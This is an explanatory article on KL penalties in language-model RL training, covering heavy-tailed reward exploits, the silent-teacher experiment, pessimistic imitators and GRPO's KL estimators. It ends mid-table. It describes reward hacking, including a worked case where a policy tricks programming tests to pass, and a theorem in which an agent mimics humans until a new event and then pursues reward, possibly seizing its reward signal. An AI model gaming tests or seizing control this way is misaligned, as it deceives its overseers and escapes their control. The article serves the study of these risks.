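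By Theorem 1, if a reference distribution has a heavy tail, there is another distribution with both an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. By Theorem 2, if the tail is light, limiting the divergence also limits the mean, and the mean approaches the reference's as the divergence goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models. It requires only that each chosen token fully determine the next state and that the reward depend solely on the finished text, as in ordinary RLHF.

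If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, some policies can achieve arbitrarily high reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy while being no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Theorem 4 shows that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as the KL coefficient falls toward zero. In this favorable case, the penalty isn't needed to protect true utility.

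### Extreme reward at vanishing divergence

The proof of Theorem 1 is a recipe. Choose a high threshold $t$ and scale up everything above it until it has a total probability of $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Each of those outcomes is worth more than $t$, so together they add at least about $c$ to the mean. The divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X > t)}$$

In a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the whole expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

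Take a reference whose reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-2}$, and raise that probability to $10/t$. With this tail, rewards above $t$ average $2t$, so the mean rises by about 20 wherever we put the threshold:

| Threshold $t$ | Probability above $t$, reference | Probability above $t$, new policy | Rise in mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | about 20 | 0.60 nats |
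| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 20 | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | about 20 | 0.00015 nats |

The same trick fails with an exponential tail. If the reference exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, raising that probability to $10/t$ increases the mean by about 10 and requires a divergence of about 10 nats, whether $t$ is 10,000 or a million.

In the last row of the table, the policy writes what the reference would have written in 99,999 of every 100,000 responses. The reward still rises enormously, but training has failed, because all it added was a rare output with an absurdly high score. A line of nonsense once in 100,000 responses is harmless, but a destructive command at that rate might not be.

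The Bayesian formula also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Its normalizing constant $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under that policy, is then infinite for every positive $\beta$, so no optimal policy exists.

### Looking for heavy tails in real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat version of Llama 7B. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random text was ambiguous, but random text is a poor stand-in for what a language model writes.

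Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high Starling scores, using a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safeguards. The best sequence was so unnatural that its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and would gain about 0.026 in average reward. (The printed formula has a sign that would make the gain 0.019, which is also tiny.) With the same divergence, a policy could always answer from the top one in 630,000 of Llama's responses. This sort of exploit gains so little reward for its divergence that the KL penalty discourages it.

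The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out better exploits. A reward model that accepts text of limited length has finitely many inputs, so its scores can't have a truly heavy tail. In practice, it matters whether they resemble a heavy tail over the range that training can reach.

Even with heavy tails, training might not end in catastrophe. The policies in the proof are only some of the many that score well, and which kind a run finds depends on how it learns. With a fixed coefficient, Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together, perhaps along with true utility. They worry more about a cap or target on the divergence, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used. Once a policy is at the cap and its average reward is already huge, it gains more reward by giving up some quality to make its rare exploits more extreme than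 by making them less frequent.

### When error depends on quality

The favorable theorem assumes that error is independent of utility, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate this. They also show that natural ways of relaxing the assumption fail. Suppose utility has a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is unbiased at every level of utility and noisy only for middling responses, those with utility between −1 and 1. The error is then light-tailed, yet nearly every response with an extreme proxy score is a middling one whose error happened to be large and positive.

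This kind of dependence may explain why gold scores fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. If reward models have light-tailed errors, as the two tests suggest, independence would rule out that fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large errors also tend to have features people dislike. They allow for other explanations, including that OpenAI's reward models had heavy tails.

In a forum discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, one participant argued that expected utility will mostly depend on how good the outcomes with extremely high error happen to be. Another concluded that we can predict effectively nothing without independence.

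Other theoretical work also leaves the role of tails unsettled. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Catastrophic Goodhart is closer to the weak form, since the policy ends up about as useful as the reference. But a light tail does not guarantee safety by itself. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case in which optimizing the measure drives the true goal to zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail.

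### Pass/fail rewards

A check that returns 1 or 0 has no tail. The average reward can't exceed 1, so the result about unlimited reward doesn't apply, and Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded rewards to prevent that outcome. They also warn against using them everywhere. If an agent trades stocks for a reward clipped to a fixed range, a large loss and a ruinous one earn the same reward when both fall below the range.

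Even when the reward is bounded, a rare exploit can become the policy's most common response. Suppose that on a hard programming task the reference policy writes an honest solution once in a million attempts and tricks the tests once in 10,000. Both earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. At a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each passing response, relative to failing ones, by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. It then tricks the tests 68% of the time, solves the task honestly 0.7% of the time and fails the rest. The pass rate rises from 0.01% to 69% at a KL divergence of 5.7 nats, but nearly all of the increase comes from tricking the tests.

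The earlier bound on rare events already allows for amplification on this scale. Gao and colleagues make the same point informally, noting that extremely small, well-targeted changes to a policy could substantially alter its behavior within a small KL budget. Trainers who use verifiable rewards have often dropped the penalty because they expect a check to be less exploitable than a learned reward model. The example suggests that when a check is flawed, a KL penalty of ordinary strength would not reliably have stopped the policy from exploiting it.

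### Penalties that rise faster

KL divergence lets these exploits through because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. The chi-squared divergence uses the factor itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right]$$

In the heavy-tailed example, the chi-squared divergence is about 100 in every row of the table, so moving the threshold no longer reduces the penalty for the exploit. In the programming example, a policy that always tricks the tests has a KL divergence of 9.2 and a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000.

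*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rényi divergences, a family indexed by an order. The Rényi divergence becomes the KL divergence as the order approaches 1, and equals $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. As the order goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest factor by which the policy multiplies any response's probability, which is what a quantilizer caps.

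They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds how far the reward can inflate, for a class of heavy-tailed rewards whose extremes are rarer than in the $t^{-2}$ example. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward through particular tokens, higher-order penalties limited extreme scores and kept proxy and gold rewards in better agreement than KL did.

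### Penalizing the states an agent reaches

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, also prefer the chi-squared divergence, but they would apply it to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual KL penalty instead compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation.

Their main example is a simulated patient with diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin, so the trained policy gives slightly less of it. The penalty on actions stays low because each dose is close to what the reference would have given. But the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range, which the reference would seldom have allowed. A penalty on occupancy rises as the glucose moves out of that range.

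Part of the problem comes from averaging the KL divergence over steps. If an agent makes one unusual decision at the start of a long task and then acts as the reference policy would in its new circumstances, the average divergence per step is negligible, but almost every state the agent visits afterwards may be one the reference rarely reaches.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward over the situations and actions that the reference produces, and measure each gain in standard deviations of its own reward. Then

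$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees that the true reward has improved too. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

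They then trained policies on faulty proxies in several environments and measured the true reward, where higher is better. The table gives medians over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty:

| | Traffic control (thousands) | Glucose control (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Trained with no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
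| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as on actions |

Each penalty prevented the disastrous results that occurred without one. In the glucose task, the penalties on actions only left the policy performing about as well as it had at the start, while the occupancy penalty made it perform much better than the reference. In RLHF, chi-squared's advantage over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

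The RLHF column has no separate occupancy result because the two kinds of penalty are the same when a model writes a single response and stops. Laidlaw and colleagues expected them to differ once developers trained language models over long conversations or with tools, where the model's actions change what it sees next. Switching to an occupancy penalty would not solve the problem of heavy tails, though. Kwa and colleagues point out that the weakness they found is in KL divergence itself and remains when the divergence is measured over the states a policy reaches.

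## The silent teacher experiment

The penalties described so far all measure distance from a reference policy, so they keep a model close to human behavior only if the reference behaves as people do. A language model only imitates people, and it learns to do so from a finite amount of text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argued that an optimizer can exploit the difference between the imitation and real human behavior. They proved this for an idealized imitator. They also trained a language model to play a teacher under a strict KL budget, and it learned to stay silent.

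### Close to the imitator, far from people

Let $\tau$ be the policy of the people we trust, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model that imitates them, and $\pi$ the policy that RL produces. Pretraining makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ small, because it raises the probability of text that people wrote. The KL penalty keeps $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ small. But we want $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \tau)$ to be small, and the other two being small doesn't guarantee this.

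It would nearly follow for ordinary distances. If two houses are each within a mile of the station, they are within two miles of each other. This is the triangle inequality, and KL divergence doesn't obey it. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a coin. Suppose the trusted person always chooses tails, and the imitator chooses heads 5% of the time. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tau \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log\frac{1}{0.95} \approx 0.05 \text{ nats}$$

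Now let the trained policy be identical to the imitator, so that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is zero. It also chooses heads 5% of the time, which the person never does, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \tau) = 0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0} + 0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{1} = \infty$$

The same thing happens if the imitator chooses heads one time in a billion. The divergence from the person can be infinite no matter how small we make the two divergences from the imitator.

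RL did nothing in this example, but it could make matters worse. A policy that always chose heads would be only 3 nats from the imitator.

More data helps, but slowly. If an imitator starts with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and observes $n$ tails in a row, Bayes' rule gives heads a probability of $1/(n+2)$. A policy that always chooses heads has a KL divergence from the imitator of 6.9 nats after a thousand tails and 13.8 nats after a million. In a situation absent from the imitator's data, even this slow improvement almost disappears.

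### Switching behavior when something new happens

The main theorem concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. The imitator considers every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler explanations start with more weight. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule after each observed action. No computer can do this exactly, but it is a standard model of careful, open-minded reasoning.

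Choose an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the agent being about to email the White House. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program that might describe the person. Write another that behaves identically until $E$ happens and then pursues the highest reward. This takes only Δ extra bits, mostly to describe $E$, the reward and a search for rewarding actions.
2. The new program's starting weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's.
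3. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of data from before $E$ can change that ratio.
4. Since this works for every program, the programs that switch to pursuing reward together hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's credence when $E$ happens. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it.

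The log-ratio between the two can't exceed the logarithm of $2^{\Delta}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{reward}} \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \Delta \log 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}$$

(The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the bound looser than the proof allows.)

This bound covers everything the policy does after $E$, no matter how long it runs, and holds even if the people in the training data would never behave that way. An agent could copy the reference until $E$ happens, which adds no divergence, and then use its whole KL budget to switch behavior. Cohen and colleagues worry about cases where near-maximal reward is dangerous, for instance because the only way to get it permanently is to seize control of the reward signal.

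The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound and affects it only because a longer history leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, though some always remain. For example, let $E$ be the moment when the number of steps reaches the next power of two. After a million steps that is $2^{20}$, and writing the exponent 20 takes five binary digits. After a trillion steps it is $2^{40}$, and writing 40 takes six. A million times more data therefore adds about one bit to the event's description and 0.7 nats to the bound. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

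How worrying this is depends on the size of Δ, which the theorem does not specify. The researchers describe its fixed part as small, enough code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. Another part depends on the target reward and the probability of the history so far, and they acknowledge that it is harder to interpret. The bound would be 21 nats if Δ were 30 bits, and 693 nats if Δ were 1,000 bits. The second figure is far above any budget discussed so far for a single response, but for an agent that writes a million tokens over its lifetime, it is only 0.0007 nats per token. The theorem therefore gives more reason to worry about long-running agents than about chatbots that write a single answer.

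Replacing KL with another measure could make things worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that if we limit this distance instead, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the faulty reward, even when the reference policy is the trusted people.

### A reward for cheerful students

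To see whether anything similar happens with a real model, the researchers set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. The agent being trained wrote the teacher's lines. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with no instruction tuning, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's reference policy. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

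The researchers first tried the usual KL penalty with a fixed coefficient. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They therefore built a hard KL limit into the policy, using a small network that took Mixtral's internal activations as input. At each token, this network proposed a new distribution and the share of the remaining KL budget to use. The program then mixed the proposal with Mixtral's own distribution so that the divergence matched that share as closely as possible. The budget rose gradually during training to 10 or 20 nats per episode.

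With 20 nats, the agent learned to give blank replies. The student then replied with blank lines too, which the classifier scored as neutral, or 0.5. Because rewards added up over the episode and blank turns are short, many neutral exchanges could earn more than a few positive ones. Suppose a silent exchange takes 8 tokens and a real one takes 40. An episode then has room for 32 silent exchanges, worth 16 units of reward, but only 6 real ones, worth at most 6. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for still more exchanges.

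With a KL budget of 10 nats, the agent could not make every reply blank or change the spacing. It still used nearly all of the budget to move toward silence, with moderate success. In one conversation, the student said "I didn't want to bother you" and the teacher did not reply.

### Most of the divergence comes early

The agent used much of its KL budget in the first few replies, and staying silent after that used very little more. Mixtral continues patterns in text, so once a transcript contains several blank replies, another blank reply becomes likely.

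Suppose Mixtral would leave the first reply blank 1% of the time, the second 10%, the third 50%, and every later one 98%. Making the first three blank takes 7.6 nats, and another twenty add only 0.4. If the probability had stayed at 1%, the same 23 blank replies would have taken 106 nats. The theorem relies on the same effect, in which starting a new but simple behavior takes many nats and continuing it takes few.

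This also means that a longer episode does not dilute the effect. The researchers retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of blank replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20. The researchers concluded that people who train language models should think about total KL divergence, not divergence per token.

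*Sparse but Critical* (2026), a more recent study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, found a related pattern in training on math problems. The team compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after RL with each of two recipes. One recipe left the next-token distribution almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and the other at more than 98%. On average, the changes were largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise at the end. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the original model's responses recovered the gains from training. These results support the idea that a few early choices can redirect a long response, but they don't confirm Cohen and colleagues' explanation, because the team used a different measure of divergence and individual responses varied widely.

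The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to compare pairs of teacher transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

More optimization usually made the teacher worse and simpler. The published margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, which is what about 300 independent comparisons would give. They don't seem to include variation between training runs.

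### How well the experiment supports the theorem

There were only seven training runs, three with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others. That is reasonable for studying what a well-optimized agent does, but the discarded run is relevant evidence about how often a 10-nat budget prevents an exploit. The seven runs took about 25 days on two GPUs, so more would have been expensive. All of them used the same scenario and reward.

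The experiment tested only part of the theorem. Mixtral is a neural network trained to predict text, not a Bayesian reasoner that weighs every possible program, although both are meant to achieve the same kind of accuracy. Nothing unprecedented had to happen before the agent changed its behavior. The theorem also relies on the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions. Silence was probably the best policy for this reward, though the researchers didn't prove it, and they acknowledge that it was a simple behavior that happened to score well, rather than one that was simple because it was optimal. The experiment did show that an optimizer can push a predictive model into a simple behavior that the model would rarely produce by itself.

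It is harder to show that the agent ended up further from people than from Mixtral. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to turn a behavior that occurs in one in 22,000 conversations into a certainty. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations keep giving blank answers to remarks like the student's even that often. If they are right, an agent that always did this would be more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training data, while remaining within 10 nats of Mixtral.

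That is plausible, but nobody counted such conversations, and web text includes blank templates and broken transcripts. The 10-nat agent was also not always silent. If it followed the pattern in half its conversations, that alone would put it at least 10 nats from people only if they did so less than once in about 2 billion conversations. For an always-silent agent with a 20-nat budget, the threshold is one in 485 million. If silent teachers were more common than that in the training data, a penalty measured from people might have permitted the same behavior. The experiment would then show a rare behavior becoming common, as any KL budget allows, rather than a flaw in the imitation.

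### An imitator that asks for help

To fix the problem, Cohen and colleagues propose a different reference policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed to act in a person's place. It ranks its models of the person by how well the evidence supports them. It keeps each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action $a$, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives:

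$$\nu_\alpha(a) = \min_{\nu \,\in\, \text{models kept}} \nu(a)$$

Suppose one model assigns tea a probability of 70% and coffee 30%, while another assigns tea 40% and coffee 60%. The imitator chooses tea 40% of the time and coffee 30% of the time. The remaining 30% of the time, it asks the person what to do.

If the models it keeps include a correct model of the person, $\mu$, then $\nu_\alpha(a)$ can never exceed $\mu(a)$. The log-ratio to the imitator is then at least as large as the log-ratio to the person, so

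$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \mu)$$

A policy within 10 nats of this pessimistic imitator must also be within 10 nats of the person. The imitator gives an action zero probability if any model it keeps does. In the coin example, once it keeps a model in which the person never chooses heads, it gives heads zero probability, and no finite KL budget then allows heads. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages over its models, so heads remains possible if even one of them gives it a positive probability.

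The correct model is kept at every step with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its starting weight. If $w$ is one in a million and α is one in 100 million, this bound is 99%. But choosing α requires an estimate of $w$, and the list of models has to include a correct one. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* concedes that this is unrealistic in many settings.

The 2021 paper tested the imitator in a simulated travel agency, where it learned to recommend restaurants to three clients who would quit if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or on about 4% of the requests, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

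The theoretical guarantee is much weaker. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking must be finite, but the number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability at step $t$ were $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of the cubes would be finite, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. With equal starting weights for all the models in the travel example, the bound on the sum is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, which is too large to be useful in practice.

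Nobody yet knows how to build a language model that works this way. Ordinary training produces one set of predictions, with no rival models whose disagreements we could check. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is good reason to think it includes all the relevant possibilities. Frequent questions would also be a problem. If the imitator asked for help at 1% of tokens, fewer than one in a hundred 500-token responses would finish without a question.

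*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) developed a related method that can run on existing models. It combines several models, some of which may be unsafe, and favors outputs that have a reasonable probability even under the models that give them the lowest probability. If it can't find such an output after a set number of tries, it gives no answer. The method limits the risk of unsafe output even when no one knows which models are safe, but it depends on the safe ones agreeing. Even harmless language models may give high probability to very different texts, so the method might often refuse to answer. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a related theoretical paper, also left open how to turn its results into practical guardrails.

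### Replies, and a claim that dated quickly

In a forum discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one person objected that the plan works only until we want an AI to do something we couldn't do ourselves. Someone else replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past behavior probably is too. A further reply was that rewards may generalize further than behavior, since we could sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if no person would think of some of the steps. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say that staying close to human behavior could limit a system's abilities, and that they are aiming for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman" performance.

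Another commenter compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, where a tiny change makes a classifier mislabel the picture, and suggested also measuring how improbable a summary of the whole conversation would be. A long series of blank replies adds little divergence token by token, but "the teacher ignored the student throughout" might be a very improbable summary. Nobody in the discussion had tested this.

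The 2024 paper also states that the most advanced language models at the time were all RL agents with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. The abstract of the conference version, by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), repeats this claim, but the claim no longer describes published recipes. DAPO, one of the two recipes that the Qwen team studied, has no KL term.

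## The KL term in GRPO and how it is estimated

The arguments so far assume that training applies the KL penalty as the objective states it, but many reasoning models are trained with a KL term that does something else. This term comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath report and used again in 2025 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO and its relatives are now the most widely used algorithms for RLVR, so a flaw in their KL term affects much of the recent evidence about the penalty.

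### From the reward to the loss

PPO usually trains a second network to predict how much reward a response will earn. GRPO drops that network and compares responses with each other. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Clipped updates like those in PPO then raise or lower the probability of every token in each response.

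InstructGPT's training method subtracts the KL penalty from the reward before computing advantages, whereas GRPO adds a separate KL term to the loss. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards therefore rescales the reward but not the penalty. If rewards are 0 or 1 and half of a group is correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so one nat of KL offsets only 0.5β of raw reward. When one response in 64 is correct, one nat offsets about β/8. The same β is thus a weaker anchor on prompts where success is rare, and these are also the prompts where an exploit can increase reward the most.

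### Three ways to estimate the divergence

Computing the exact KL divergence between two language models' responses is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens. The divergence at a single position requires only a sum over the vocabulary, but storing all those probabilities for a 10,000-token response takes about 4 gigabytes per model, so trainers usually use only the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

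John Schulman, who also led the work on PPO, compared three estimators in a 2020 blog post. For a sampled token, let $x = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Then

$$k_1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad k_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^2, \qquad k_3 = x - 1 - \log x$$

In the earlier example, the reference answers curtly 10% of the time and training raises that to 50%. If a single token decides the tone, the curt token has $\pi$ = 0.5 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ = 0.1, so $x$ = 0.2. The polite token has $\pi$ = 0.5 and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ = 0.9, so $x$ = 1.8.

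| | Curt token sampled | Polite token sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 1.61 | −0.59 | 0.51 |
| $k_2$ | 1.30 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| $k_3$ | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

The true divergence is 0.51 nats, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are unbiased and $k_2$ is not. $k_3$ is also never negative and varies less between samples here, which made it attractive.

That advantage can disappear when the policy has become much narrower than the reference. In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated the divergence of a narrow normal distribution from a wide one, using 10,000 points sampled from the narrow one. The true value was 1.13 nats. Over four attempts, $k_1$ gave between 1.126 and 1.135, while $k_3$ gave between 0.66 and 0.98.

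The same thing can happen with tokens. Suppose the reference picks a token 90% of the time and the trained policy picks it almost always. The divergence is 0.105 nats. At almost every sample, $k_1$ gives that value, while $k_3$ gives 0.005. The average of $k_3$ is still correct in theory, but the remaining 0.1 nats comes from enormous values on tokens that the policy has almost stopped producing, which a run may never sample. A training chart based on $k_3$ can therefore miss most of the divergence when a policy becomes more certain of what it already preferred.

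### The right average with the wrong gradient

To apply a penalty, training needs its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each response and how often each response occurs:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y)]$$

Shah and colleagues point out that putting an estimator $k$ in the loss gives only one term of the gradient, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$, because automatic differentiation does not pass through the sampling step. Subtracting the estimator from the reward gives only the other term, $\mathbb{E}[k \nabla \log \pi]$. Whether the missing term matters depends on the estimator.

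In the example, let $q$ be the probability of a curt answer. At $q$ = 0.5, the true KL divergence rises at a rate of log 9, or 2.20 nats per unit of $q$. Each estimator gives these rates:

| | Average value | Rate when subtracted from the reward | Rate when added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.51 | 2.20 | 0 |
| $k_2$ | 0.73 | 1.12 | 2.20 |
| $k_3$ | 0.51 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
| Correct | 0.51 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

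$k_1$ and $k_3$ both estimate the KL correctly on average, but neither gives the correct expected gradient when placed in the loss, which is where GRPO uses $k_3$. In the loss, $k_1$ only adds noise, because the reference's log-probability is a constant with zero gradient and the gradient of the remaining term averages to zero. $k_2$ is a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient in the loss is correct on average.

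A KL penalty in the opposite direction, the forward KL $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$, would also give a rate of exactly 1.60. Shah and colleagues show that, in general, GRPO's term has the same effect on the policy at each token as a forward KL penalty, although the preceding tokens come from the policy's own responses.

Putting $k_3$ in the loss weakens the anchor on tokens that training has made much more likely. With a correct gradient, the pull on a sampled token is proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which keeps growing as the token becomes less probable under the reference. With $k_3$, the pull is proportional to $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, which never exceeds 1. For a token that training has made ten times as likely, the two values are 2.3 and 0.9; for one made a thousand times as likely, they are 6.9 and 0.999. The hope that the penalty would fall most heavily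 on behavior that people almost never show depends on the pull continuing to grow, which it does not do with $k_3$.

By contrast, using $k_3$ in the loss makes the pull toward the reference too strong for tokens that the policy has nearly abandoned. If training cuts a token's probability from 1% to one in a million, the pull is −9.2 with the correct gradient and −9,999 with $k_3$ in the loss. The policy samples that token only once in a million tries, so in practice the pull is absent for long stretches and then very large when the token appears.

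The formula for the optimal policy no longer applies either. Suppose a one-token answer earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference gives that answer 1% of the time. Leaving aside GRPO's rescaling of rewards, the two penalties lead to these probabilities for the rewarded answer:

| β | Correct gradient | $k_3$ in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 90% |

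Whether GRPO's KL term is the looser or the tighter anchor depends on β, so β values are hard to compare between recipes that place the term differently.

A KL loss computed token by token also leaves out the effect of early tokens on later divergence. Suppose one opening word often leads to a passage that diverges from the reference by 10 nats, while another leads to ordinary text. Subtracting the divergence from the reward discourages the first opening. A token-by-token loss pulls each word of the later passage toward the reference, but it does not discourage the opening that led there. Liu and colleagues prove that $k_2$ in the loss matches $k_1$ in the reward, but their proof treats the whole response as a single action. When $k_2$ is applied to each token separately, it has the same limitation as other token-by-token losses.

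### Training with each version

Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition math problems, with the starting model as the reference and β between 0.05 and 1. Putting $k_1$ in the loss made several runs unstable, and every Qwen run with $k_1$ in the loss collapsed when they took four updates per batch of samples. Putting $k_3$ in the reward caused full or partial collapse at every β.

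Training was stable both with $k_1$ in the reward, which has the correct gradient, and with GRPO's $k_3$ in the loss. With Qwen at β = 0.05, $k_1$ in the reward had an average relative advantage over $k_3$ in the loss of 6% on math tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. With Llama, the advantage was 16% on math and 4% on the sciences. Using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also scored higher than using it in the loss alone.

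These results measure the models' abilities and don't show that the correct version kept the policy closer to its reference. The same β also doesn't give the penalty the same strength in both versions. The researchers measured the forward KL divergence of the Qwen models, which was lower with $k_3$ in the loss, as expected from a term that acts like a forward KL, but they could not use this to explain the difference in scores.

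Liu and colleagues used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5-Math models on about 7,300 math problems, with β = 0.5. Average scores on math and general reasoning tests were:

| | 7B, math | 7B, general | 1.5B, math | 1.5B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
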